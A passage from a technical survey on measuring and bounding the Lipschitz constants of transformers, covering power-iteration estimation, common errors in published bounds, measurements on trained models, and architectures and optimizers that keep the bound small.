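The simplest test is to take small steps in random directions and compare the change in output with the length of the step. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) does this with 30 directions per input and keeps the largest ratio. It reports about 4.4 for one pretrained graph network and 20 for another, and takes the small variation between inputs as support for its assumption that the networks are Lipschitz. But in $D$ dimensions, a random step has about $1/\sqrt D$ of its length along any given direction. Suppose the Jacobian for 1024 tokens of width 1024 stretches one direction by 100 and removes all the others. A random step then gives a ratio of about 0.1. Random steps measure the root mean square of the singular values, which can vary little between inputs even if the largest singular value is very large.

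Power iteration finds the most sensitive direction without ever storing the Jacobian. Automatic differentiation software can compute a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), $Jv$, and a vector-Jacobian product (VJP), $J^\top u$, which is what backpropagation uses. Start from a random $v$ of length 1:

1. Compute $u=Jv$ with a JVP. Its length $\|u\|$ is the current estimate.
2. Compute $w=J^\top u$ with a VJP.
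3. Replace $v$ by $w/\|w\|$ and go back to step 1.

This is the same iteration that an earlier section used for a weight matrix, with $J$ in place of $W$. Each estimate is the factor by which $J$ stretches one vector, so apart from rounding it is a lower bound on the local constant in the Frobenius norm. The product $v\cdot w$ is the square of the estimate. Castin and colleagues state this correctly in their main text, but in their appendix they write that the product converges to the norm itself, so anyone who copies the appendix has to add a square root.

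Each round of power iteration takes as much compute as a few forward passes and avoids storing the full Jacobian, which for 1024 tokens of width 768 would have $6\cdot10^{11}$ entries and take up 2.5 terabytes in 32-bit precision. The method is practical for whole models of moderate size. Yudin and colleagues ran it on the image model ViT-B, without its first embedding layer, at every test image in CIFAR-100.

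#### What can go wrong

The iteration can appear to have converged when it has not. *Expert-Data Alignment Governs Generation Quality in Decentralized Diffusion Models* (2026) stops if the estimate changes by less than 0.5% between rounds 9 and 10, and otherwise runs up to 20 rounds. Suppose one singular value is 10 and a million others are 9. After ten rounds the estimate is still 9.0001 and barely changing, because only a millionth of the random start's squared length lay along the direction with singular value 10. That share takes about 33 rounds to reach half, and after 50 rounds the estimate is 9.999.

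Estimating the norm requires both JVPs and VJPs. The pseudocode in *Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces* (2025) repeats JVPs alone, and *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) repeats VJPs alone before a final JVP. For example, the linear map that sends $(x,y,z)$ to $(x,10z,0)$ has norm 10, but repeating either product alone leads to the direction $(1,0,0)$ after two steps and returns 1. Alternating them finds the direction $(0,0,1)$ and returns 10. Repeating one product is a method for finding eigenvectors, which match the most stretched directions only for special matrices, such as symmetric ones.

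Low precision can make a valid bound appear violated when we compare two forward passes. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, perturbed a token in a language model running in 16-bit arithmetic. Below a certain step size, the change in the output stopped shrinking and stayed near $5\cdot10^{-4}$, the spacing between neighbouring 16-bit numbers at the output's magnitude. Dividing this by a step of $10^{-6}$ would suggest a stretch of about 500. A JVP in 32-bit arithmetic avoids the problem because it does not subtract two nearly equal outputs.

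#### Other norms, upper limits and weights

To test a bound in the max-token norm, we change two steps. After the JVP, we keep only the output token that moved farthest and set the rest of $u$ to zero. After the VJP, we rescale each token's part of $w$ to length 1. The method now estimates the largest movement of any output token when no input token moves by more than 1. The estimate never decreases between rounds, but it can settle below the true maximum.

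The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is an upper limit on the local constant. It equals the square root of the average of $\|J^\top u\|^2$ over random vectors $u$ with independent standard normal entries. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) estimates it with such random projections. Power iteration gives a lower limit, so the two together bracket the local constant at one input, up to sampling error. The bracket can be wide. For the identity map in a million dimensions, it runs from 1 to 1000.

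A weight bound can be checked by differentiating one output token with respect to a weight matrix instead of the input. Power iteration finds the most that token can move per unit of Frobenius norm of the weight change $\Delta W$. The spectral norm of $\Delta W$ is never larger than its Frobenius norm, so the result must not exceed the weight bound.

### Measurements on trained models

Castin and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of their $\sqrt n$ theorem with real attention layers in 2024. They used BERT and the smallest GPT-2, each with 12 layers of width 768. They took text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles and cut ten sequences of every even length from 2 to 100 tokens. They recorded the token vectors entering an attention layer and used power iteration to estimate the layer's local Lipschitz constant at those inputs. The local constant grew roughly like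 $n^{1/4}$ in BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. Between 2 and 100 tokens, $n^{1/4}$ grows by a factor of 2.7, while $\sqrt n$ grows by a factor of 7.1.

They then searched for inputs with a larger local constant. Gradient ascent worked poorly, so they built sequences from an eigenvector of one head's score matrix, as in the proof of their lower bound. On these sequences, the local constant grew like $\sqrt n$. In BERT, the constructed tokens had about the same norm as real ones. In the random GPT-2, they needed a norm of 100 instead of the usual 27.7, and smaller norms gave slower growth.

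In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant on ordinary text could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, because the average norm of the tokens after normalization changed with sequence length. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the model's learned position vectors. The faster growth is consistent with the theorem, which holds the bound $B$ on token norm fixed as $n$ grows.

Newer measurements on larger models do not confirm $n^{1/4}$ as a general rule. Jaca and colleagues ran 50 rounds of power iteration on the attention layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The local constant exceeded 1 in every layer and grew roughly as $\sqrt n$. The results were qualitatively the same in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

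They attribute the amplification to the score path, arguing that averaging values cannot enlarge a change by more than the norm of the value and output matrices. That is true in the max-token norm, but they measured in the Frobenius norm, where the value path alone can contribute a factor of $\sqrt n$ if many positions attend to the same token. Rerunning the iteration with the softmax weights frozen would separate the two paths.

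Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed full Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They fed each layer only the last token of a passage. With one token in the context, its softmax weight is always 1, so the score path adds nothing to the Jacobian, and no other token contributes. Their Jacobians therefore include the MLP, the normalization and a fixed linear map, but not the part of attention that dominates the bounds.

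The product of all 32 layer Jacobians in Llama stretched inputs mainly along about 7 of 4096 directions. A random step has only about 4% of its length in those directions, which is another reason not to rely on random tests. In OLMo, the number of such directions was about 326 with random weights, and training reduced it to 42.

Xu and colleagues measured the training loss of LLaMA-2-7B instead of the layer outputs. The loss is a single number, so its Jacobian is a gradient, and one backward pass gives the exact norm. The norm was below 0.02 for almost every token in their sample, but a few tokens had far larger gradients, which determined the maximum. The average is also a valid but weak lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. They used it to compare versions of a model and found that storing the weights in 3 bits clearly raised the gradients while the loss hardly changed. A small loss gradient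 does not limit how far the outputs move in directions that don't affect the loss.

### Where the slack comes from

The multiplication rule assumes that each layer receives a change in exactly the direction it stretches most. Consider

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ each have norm 10, so the rule bounds the norm of their product by 100. But $M_2M_1$ is the identity, which has norm 1. The bound can also be loose when layers don't undo each other. Suppose each of 24 layers stretches one direction by 10 and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If the 24 directions are perpendicular to one another, the whole network has norm 10, while the product of the layer norms is $10^{24}$.

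Fernando and Guitchounts measured how well successive layers line up by comparing the 64 output directions a layer stretches most with the 64 input directions the next layer stretches most. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 for random directions at width 4096. The measured overlap was 0.016 in Llama and 0.032 in OLMo. At an overlap of 0.016, a change that leaves one layer along its 64 output directions has on average only about an eighth of its length along the next layer's 64 input directions.

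The alignment was stronger in OLMo without the skip connections, averaging 0.06 and reaching 0.15 in some middle layers. Fernando and Guitchounts also cite a study of more than 30 models by Aubry and colleagues, which found alignment between layers when it left out the skip connections. The amount of slack caused by misalignment therefore depends on the model and on what counts as a layer. Even if the average alignment over ordinary text is low, the layers could still align on an unusual input.

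The bound $1+L$ for a residual addition is loose for a similar reason. It can be reached only if the change a block adds points the same way as the change in its input. Jaca and colleagues followed a small random change to one token through all the layers of their model. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle, and shrank near the end, whereas a product of factors $1+L$ can only grow.

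Normalization contributes the most slack in the GPT-2-sized example. The network could reach the product of the worst-case slopes only if the running sum were nearly constant across its entries at all 24 normalizations, even though the blocks in between keep adding to it.

The rules for combining heads assume that the same input change is the worst case for every head. Suppose each of 12 heads responds only to its own 64 of the 768 coordinates, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The stacked output then also has a constant of 1, because the squared length of the input change is split among the heads. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives 3.5, and adding the heads' constants gives 12. Yudin and colleagues add the constants, even though their formula is for stacked outputs.

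In the MLP, the bound ignores which hidden units are active together. For a gated MLP at a given token, the exact Jacobian is

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\text{up}}+\mathrm{diag}(t)\,W_{\text{gate}}\big),$$

with $s=\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)$ and $t=(W_{\text{up}}x)\odot\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_{\text{gate}}x)$. Jaca and colleagues computed it token by token. Its norm was above 1 in every layer. They also derived a simple estimate of the average squared stretch, which needs only the Frobenius norms of the three matrices and the mean squares of $s$ and $t$. It matched the measurements well except in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens raised the average. The estimate describes random directions, so it cannot replace an upper limit.

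Nair's measurements showed that softmax adds almost no looseness in the worst case. The factor that matters most in a particular model can be found by replacing the worst-case values in the bound with measured ones, one at a time, and seeing how far the product falls. The result is no longer a guarantee, but it shows where a better derivation would help. These factors compound with depth, and one trained transformer in the next section has a bound of $10^{264}$.

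### Exact constants and semidefinite bounds

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do it for every network. The local constant at a single input is easy to compute, but searching over all inputs for the largest one is hard. For small ReLU networks, the search over on-off patterns can still be solved as a mixed-integer program, which is one of six families of methods that Luo and colleagues list in their review.

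Semidefinite programming gives up exactness but can do much better than multiplying norms. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced the method for MLPs in 2019. It starts from the fact that ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1. If the input of a hidden unit changes by $\Delta z$ and its output by $\Delta h$, then $\Delta h$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z$, and therefore

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z-\Delta h)\ge0 .$$

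The inequality for each unit holds whether the unit is on, off or switching. The method multiplies each inequality by a non-negative number and adds them up, choosing the multipliers so that the sum proves the smallest possible bound.

The small MLP from an earlier section shows how it works. Its hidden units receive $3x_1$ and $4x_1+5x_2$, and its output is $h_1-h_2$. With multipliers $\tfrac{41}{6}$ and 2, the following inequality holds for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$:

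$$41\,\|\Delta x\|^2-(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)^2\;\ge\;\tfrac{41}{6}\,\Delta h_1(\Delta z_1-\Delta h_1)+2\,\Delta h_2(\Delta z_2-\Delta h_2).$$

In the real network the right side is never negative, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt{41}\approx6.40$ times the input change. Here this bound is the exact Lipschitz constant, whereas multiplying the norms gave 9.49. In general, the method gives only an upper bound. A computer can search for the best multipliers because the squared bound and the multipliers enter the inequality linearly. But the search takes a lot of computation. For an MLP that widens 1024 numbers to 3072, it involves a matrix with 4096 rows that must have no negative eigenvalues.

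Attention does not fit this scheme directly. Softmax alone would, because it is the gradient of a convex function and has slope at most 1/2, so changes in the scores $s$ and attention weights $p$ satisfy $\|\Delta p\|^2\le\tfrac12\,\Delta p\cdot\Delta s$. But attention also multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and the slopes of these products depend on the size of the inputs. The number of scores is another obstacle, since a head with 1024 tokens has about a million. Nothing comparable seems to be established yet for complete softmax attention layers, and the practical way to get a smaller bound is to use a local one, such as that of Yudin and colleagues.

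One can still use semidefinite bounds for the MLPs and the derived bounds for everything else. In the GPT-2-sized example, this would tighten the overall bound only slightly, because the MLP steps contribute little to it.

### A checklist of common errors

- Mixing norms. The argument of Jaca and colleagues about the value path combines a max-token fact with a Frobenius measurement. A good test is the head in which every position copies the first token, because its constants in the two norms differ by the full $\sqrt n$.
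- Losing a factor of $\sqrt n$. It usually disappears when a proof replaces the Euclidean length of a row of scores by its largest entry. Repeat the measurement at several sequence lengths and see whether it outgrows the bound.
- Leaving out the domain. An attention bound without a limit on token length is wrong, however small its weights. The LayerNorm constant in *LAWS* covers only token vectors whose variance is at least $\varepsilon$, so a product that uses it holds only where every token meets this condition.
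- Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero. Jaca and colleagues write RMSNorm without it, which makes little difference for the tokens they measured but would leave a global bound infinite. The bound has to use the value in the model's code, inside the square root.
- Quoting a local constant as a global one. *Conditioning Matters* (2026), a paper on image editing, measures local constants along the path of a diffusion model and reports their 95th percentile as "the empirical Lipschitz constant". That leaves out the largest values, which are the ones that matter for a guarantee.
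- Treating an estimated matrix norm as proven. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) updates its estimate with one round of power iteration per training step, starting from the previous vectors. It states that if the norm grows by a factor $\rho$, the estimate is too low by at most $\rho$. But if a matrix changes from $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, its norm stays at 2, while an iteration that starts from the old direction returns 1.

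## Keeping the bound small by architecture and training

The bound of $10^{101}$ for the GPT-2-sized model is a product of factors that nobody had tried to keep small. The model's designers could have reduced it by changing the residual additions, the attention formula, the constant $\varepsilon$ in the normalization, and the norms of the weight matrices. Averaging the residuals stops the additions from increasing the bound as long as every block has a bound of about 1, which is harder to achieve.

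### Replacing dot-product attention

Dot-product attention is steep when a position splits its attention between tokens that are far apart. Kim and colleagues designed L2 attention to prevent this. It scores tokens by their distance, using the same matrix $W$ for queries and keys:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

A token's score with itself is 0, which no other score can exceed, and the weight on another token falls exponentially with its squared distance. Take two one-dimensional tokens a distance $r$ apart, with all weights equal to 1. The first output changes with the first token at the rate

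$$p_{11}+2r^2p_{11}p_{12},\qquad p_{12}=\frac{1}{1+e^{r^2}} .$$

This never exceeds 1.31, whatever $r$ is. Dot-product attention reached 100.5 on the tokens 0 and 20.

Tying the query and key matrices is essential. Suppose instead that each token's key is twice its query, so that $s_{ij}=-(x_i-2x_j)^2$, and the tokens are $x_1=R$ and $x_2=0$. The first token's query, $R$, is equally far from the keys $2R$ and $0$, so it attends equally to both tokens, which are $R$ apart. Moving $x_2$ then changes the first output at the rate $\tfrac12-R^2$, whose magnitude grows without bound as $R$ increases.

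L2 attention also multiplies the tokens by $W^\top W/\sqrt{d_h}$ before $W_V$. A head's $W$ maps $d$ numbers to far fewer, so tokens can differ greatly in directions that do not affect the scores. Without the extra matrix, these differences would reach the output and make the score path unbounded again.

The sequence length still matters, because many distant tokens can together hold a lot of weight. With $d_h=1$ and $W=1$, suppose $n-1$ tokens all lie at squared distance $t$ from token $i$. The average squared distance under the softmax weights is

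$$\frac{(n-1)\,t\,e^{-t}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-t}} .$$

Its largest value over $t$ is the number $c_n$ that solves $c\,e^{c+1}=n-1$. This is 4.44 for 1024 tokens and grows more slowly than $\log n$. The bound for the whole layer in the Frobenius norm is

$$\mathrm{Lip}\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{d_h}}\,(4c_n+1)\,\|W_O\|\Big(\sum_h\|W^{(h)}\|^4\,\|W_V^{(h)}\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The bound printed by Kim and colleagues has $\|W^{(h)}\|^2$ where it should have $\|W^{(h)}\|^4$. For a single one-dimensional token with $W=2$ and all other weights 1, the layer multiplies its input by 4, but the printed formula gives a bound of 2. The two versions agree when the norms are 1, and the bound for one head of width 64 is then about 75 at 1024 tokens. Its main advantage over dot-product attention is that it holds for tokens of any norm.

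Castin and colleagues conclude from their $\sqrt n$ results that attention is hard to constrain independently of sequence length. For inputs of fixed length, such as images, they suggest dividing attention's output by its Lipschitz bound. This limits the Lipschitz constant to 1, but it can leave attention with almost no influence. A head with $B^2=768$, width 64 and matrices of norm 1 has $\alpha=96$, and their bound at 196 tokens is about 4,660. After the division, the head's output has length at most 0.006, whereas the token vectors have length up to 27.7. Training would have to shrink the query and key matrices before attention could contribute much.

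#### Cosine attention

LipsFormer, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the cosine of the angle between query and key as the score. It normalizes each query, key and value as $q/\sqrt{\|q\|^2+\varepsilon}$, multiplies the cosines by a constant $\tau$ and the output by a constant $\nu$. Newhouse and colleagues quote its bound:

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big(N(N-1)\,\tau\|W_K\|+(N-1)\,\tau\|W_Q\|+N\|W_V\|\Big).$$

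The factor $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ is again the steepest slope of the normalization, which is 1000 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. Newhouse and colleagues set $N$ to the head width, 128. In bounds of this type, $N$ is normally the number of tokens, so their figure for LipsFormer may be too low for long sequences.

The quadratic dependence on $N$ is avoidable. In the max-token norm, we can repeat the two-path derivation for ordinary attention, with queries, keys and values that now have length below 1:

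$$L_{\text{head}}\le\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big(\tau\|W_Q\|+\tau\|W_K\|+\|W_V\|\Big).$$

With $\tau=12$, $\nu=1$ and matrices of norm 1, the new bound is 25,000 at any sequence length, while the published formula gives 390 million at $N=128$. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 1 would lower the new bound to 25, but short queries would produce weak scores.

### Taming normalization and repeated blocks

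The same change works for RMSNorm. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, sets $\varepsilon$ equal to the square of the scale $\gamma$, so the steepest slope $\gamma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 1. In the GPT-2-sized example, this would lower the bound from $10^{101}$ to $2\cdot10^{44}$, because the slope of 1 would no longer depend on an assumption about the inputs.

Pethick also saves a factor of 2 by bounding normalization together with the gated MLP that follows it. With $\gamma=\varepsilon=1$, RMSNorm maps an input of RMS size $r$ to an output of size $r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and its slope there is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The gated MLP's Lipschitz bound is proportional to the size of its input, so the combined bound is proportional to the product $r/(1+r^2)$, which is at most $\tfrac12$. Multiplying the worst-case output size by the worst-case slope would give 1, which is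 loose because the slope is 1 only at the zero vector, where the output size is 0.

A gated MLP still needs small matrices to have a bound of 1. At width 1024 with 3072 hidden units and $\|W_{\text{down}}\|=1$, it is enough for $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ to each have a spectral norm of about 0.23 and a longest row of norm about 0.13.

Some models apply the same block many times, which would ordinarily raise its bound to a high power. Pethick shows that a common design avoids this by mixing the original input $u$ back in at every step:

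$$z_{k+1}=\beta u+(1-\beta)\,T(z_k).$$

If the block $T$ has a Lipschitz bound $L>1$ with $(1-\beta)L<1$, and the iteration starts from $u$, then a change in $u$ moves the result at most $\beta/(1-(1-\beta)L)$ times as far, after any number of steps. For $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $L=1.5$ this factor is 2, whereas 24 plain repetitions of the block have a bound of $1.5^{24}$, or about 17,000.

### Limiting the singular values

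The remaining factors are the norms of the weight matrices. Any matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, so methods for limiting the norm differ in how they change $\Sigma$. The table shows the effect of one step of each method on a matrix with singular values 4, 3, 1 and 0.5. The norm limit is 2, and both kinds of decay remove 10% per step.

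| Method | Singular values after one step |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 3.6, 2.7, 0.9, 0.45 |
| Spectral weight decay | 3.6, 3, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 3, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral capping | 2, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Projection to equal singular values | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Spectral normalization enforces the limit on singular values by shrinking the whole matrix, including directions that were already small enough. Newhouse and colleagues introduce two other methods, spectral hammer and spectral capping. Spectral hammer resets only the largest singular value, so it fails when several exceed the limit at once. Spectral capping changes every singular value above the limit and leaves the rest alone.

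Computing all the singular values after every training step would be slow. Newhouse and colleagues instead use odd polynomials, which need only matrix products. For example, $WW^\top W=U\Sigma^3V^\top$, so subtracting a multiple of this product from $W$ lowers the large singular values much more than the small ones. Their soft cap applies $x-ax^3$ and then $x+ax^3$, which together give

$$x-3a^2x^5+3a^3x^7-a^4x^9 .$$

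The strength $a$ depends on the size of the training step. Suppose the limit is 2 and one step can raise a singular value to 2.1. With $a\approx0.031$, the soft cap lowers 2.1 to 2 but lowers a singular value of 0.5 by less than 0.0001.

#### Why Muon turns weight decay into a hard limit

Muon is an optimizer that replaces the singular values of each update by 1 before scaling it with the learning rate $\eta$. The update therefore has norm $\eta$, whatever the gradient was. With weight decay $\lambda$, one training step gives

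$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|\le(1-\lambda\eta)\,\|W\|+\eta .$$

If $\|W\|\le1/\lambda$, the right side is at most $1/\lambda-\eta+\eta=1/\lambda$, so the norm stays within that limit. With a decay of 0.1, for example, a norm that starts at or below 10 never exceeds 10. If the norm starts above $1/\lambda$, each step multiplies the excess by at most $1-\lambda\eta$. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick and colleagues.

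The argument gives no useful limit for AdamW, the usual optimizer, because AdamW controls the size of each entry in an update and not the update's norm. If every entry of a 3072 by 1024 matrix increases by $\eta$, the update has norm $1774\,\eta$.

Even with Muon, weight decay must be strong to reach a small limit, and strong decay erases earlier updates. A limit of 1 needs $\lambda=1$, which at a learning rate of 0.02 removes most of an update's contribution to the matrix within about 50 steps. Capping avoids this because it leaves small singular values nearly unchanged.

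The guarantees also assume exact arithmetic. In the large runs of Newhouse and colleagues, Muon's approximation could inflate a singular value of the update to 1.145, which they allowed for in the soft cap. Spectral normalization used two rounds of power iteration, and the norms exceeded the chosen limit by around 10%. A proven bound has to use accurately computed norms of the final matrices.

### Transformers trained under a bound

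Newhouse and colleagues compared these methods in 2,400 training runs. About two thirds of the runs used small MLPs that classify CIFAR-10 images, and the rest used transformers with 2 million parameters that predict Shakespeare's text character by character. They varied the optimizer, the method, the limit and the learning rate, and plotted the lowest validation loss at each level of the Lipschitz bound. Weight decay and spectral normalization reached a lower loss at a lower bound with Muon than with AdamW. In a closer comparison on the MLPs, only spectral normalization and two versions of spectral capping came within 1% of the accuracy of plain Muon with weight decay. With AdamW, spectral hammer did best, although it doesn't enforce a limit.

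One transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 in the max-token norm and predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for Andrej Karpathy's widely used baseline, which is wider and twice as deep and was trained for more steps. The comparison is not quite fair, since the baseline used AdamW and may not have been carefully tuned. Still, the result shows that a transformer can learn the statistics of text under a very small proven bound. The best loss in the sweep, 1.20, came with a bound of about 6.

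The larger models have 145 million parameters and were trained on web text. Newhouse and colleagues started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a heavily optimized training recipe, and removed its limit on the final scores and all normalization, including that of queries and keys. They added averaged residuals and an attention scale of $1/d_Q$, and limited the RMS operator norm of every matrix. They also trained their own version of LipsFormer, which does not limit the weights after initialization.

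| Model | Norm limit | Lipschitz bound | Tokens (billions) | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 | 39.5% | 160 |
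| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Same architecture, no weight limits | none | none | 0.7 | diverged | – |

Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model ranks first. The activations come from a batch of 393,000 tokens. The model with a bound of $10^{264}$ matched the baseline but needed four times as much text.

In the model with a bound of 10, most of the bound comes from multiplying the final scores by 8. With matrices of norm 1, averaged residuals keep the bound of the whole stack of layers near 1. Correcting the mistaken division by 1.1289 in the MLP bound would again make little difference, raising the model's bound to at most about 11.

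#### What the 10^264 model shows

With every norm at 16, the two-pass calculation from the section on residual blocks gives a bound of about $10^{273}$ for twelve layers, close to the published figure. About 220 of those 273 orders of magnitude come from the sizes of the token vectors, because the first pass allows the sizes to grow to about $10^{20}$ and the score path in each layer's attention bound contains the square of the size. The largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues measured was 160. If no token vector ever exceeded that RMS size, the same calculation would give about $10^{105}$. Other text might produce larger activations, so this smaller bound is not guaranteed, but more than half of the original exponent comes from sizes far larger than any the model reached on ordinary text.

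The experiment is more informative about stability. The architecture diverged without weight limits, but with limits of 1, 8 or 16 it trained without any of the usual normalization. Weight limits can thus provide some of the stability that normalization usually provides, at least at this scale. A plausible reason is that limiting the matrices kept the activations small in practice. The Lipschitz bound cannot explain the stability, because a bound of $10^{264}$ would allow even the smallest rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic to grow far beyond the format's largest number, about $3\cdot10^{38}$. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that small activations could also help with low-precision training, but they have not tested this systematically.

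### Penalizing sensitive attention

Yudin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss that makes the softmax less sensitive, instead of limiting the matrices. Their method, JaSMin, uses their bound on the norm of the softmax Jacobian for one row of attention, $g_1=p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row. For each head in each layer, JaSMin takes the logarithm of the largest $g_1$ among its rows, and the penalty sums these logarithms. Training then pushes the largest weight in a row to be either small or close to 1. For example, if $g_1\le0.09$, that weight is either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

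A second version divides $g_1$ by a similar quantity $g_k$ for the $k$-th largest weight. Since the ratio is smallest when the top $k$ weights are equal, this version favours spreading attention over at least $k$ tokens. It does not work directly with a causal mask, because the first $k-1$ positions attend to fewer than $k$ tokens and the penalty becomes infinite.

Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned the image model ViT-B with both versions and attacked the resulting models by slightly changing every pixel. The PGD attack follows the gradient for several steps, and AutoAttack is a stronger combination of attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

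| Training | No attack | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.05% | 13.11% | 2.10% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 18.90% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, $k=10$ | 91.08% | 15.47% | 2.45% |

The penalty also considerably lowered the local Lipschitz constants of the whole model on test images, while an earlier penalty on the norms of the query, key and value matrices hardly changed the average constant. But AutoAttack fools the model on more than 96% of images, so it is not robust in practice, and JaSMin provides no guarantee for inputs outside the training set. The penalty also allows a model to enlarge its attention scores until attention is nearly one-hot, which lowers the local constant at most inputs but makes attention steeper where scores are nearly tied.

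### Certified image models without ordinary attention

A certified radius needs a proven bound for the whole model, and most designers of certified image models aim for layers with a bound of 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to get such layers. The first is a penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which pushes all the singular values of $W$ close to 1 but doesn't make them exactly 1. The second is a parameterization that guarantees $W$ is orthogonal. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$, so training can change $\theta$ freely. The third is an optimizer that keeps the weights orthogonal at every step.

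None of this makes dot-product attention Lipschitz, and some designs drop attention. LipShiFT, an image model from 2025, moves information between positions by shifting features, which preserves length. LipNeXt combines a shift $S$ with an orthogonal matrix $R$ as $R^\top S(Rx)$, whose Lipschitz bound is exactly 1. Other designs keep some form of attention. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) replaces the dot product, and CertViT starts from pretrained vision transformers. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

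#### Can such models express enough?

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves that a small bound need not prevent a transformer from representing complicated functions. Its attention layer subtracts an average of the other tokens:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\eta\sum_jp_j\,Ay_j,\qquad p_j\propto e^{x^\top Ay_j}.$$

The sum is the gradient with respect to $x$ of the convex function $\log\sum_j e^{x^\top Ay_j}$, and this gradient has Lipschitz constant at most $\max_j\|Ay_j\|^2$. If $\eta \le 2/\max_j\|Ay_j\|^2$, the layer never increases the distance between two query tokens $x$ with the same context $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

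The theorem concerns real-valued functions that have Lipschitz constant 1 in the query token and a chosen constant $C$ in the context. The distance between two contexts is the average distance the tokens must move to turn one into the other. On any bounded set of tokens, transformers built from these layers can approximate every such function as closely as desired while satisfying the same two Lipschitz bounds.

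This result is reassuring but does not yet give a practical model. It establishes neither how large the network must be nor whether training would find it. The construction also adds an input map and an output vector without limiting their norms, then keeps only the networks that happen to satisfy the limits, so the weights alone do not prove the bound. The step sizes can also be tiny. If $\|Ay_j\|$ can reach 32, $\eta$ is at most about 0.002, and one layer moves a token of length 32 by at most 0.06. The paper lists the difficulty of certifying the step sizes and the restriction to a single output number as open problems.

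### Language models since 2025

No language model larger than those of July 2025 seems to have been trained since with a small enforced bound. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trains language models with what it calls a Lipschitz optimizer, which clips the spectral norms of weight matrices at a threshold and pulls the weights towards their starting values. Clipping alone does not bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant, because attention also needs a limit on the norms of the token vectors.

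Pethick derives the updates of his optimizer, Sparrow, from Lipschitz bounds, but his language-model experiments do not limit the weights either. In a small character-level model of Shakespeare, Sparrow reached Muon's final loss after 1,220 steps instead of 1,302, which suggests that deriving updates from a bound can improve training even without enforcing the bound.

### Why accuracy falls

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy, possibly because predicting text well requires steeper functions than that bound allows. Alternatively, the proven bound may be so far above the true constant that enforcing it rules out many functions that are not steep.

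In the norm that Newhouse and colleagues use, the first explanation is weak. Any predictor's next-token scores for all texts of a given length can be rescaled to fit into a range of width 10 without changing the top-ranked token. If the embeddings of different tokens are at least 1 apart in RMS, any two different texts are at least 1 apart in the max-token norm. Each score differs by at most 10 between two texts, so the scores satisfy a Lipschitz bound of 10 on all actual texts. A theorem of McShane extends each score to all the inputs in between with the same constant. A function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 can therefore match the accuracy of any language model. It can also be fairly confident, because random embeddings of RMS size 1 are about 1.4 apart, which widens the range to 14 and allows a probability of about 96% for one token out of 50,000.

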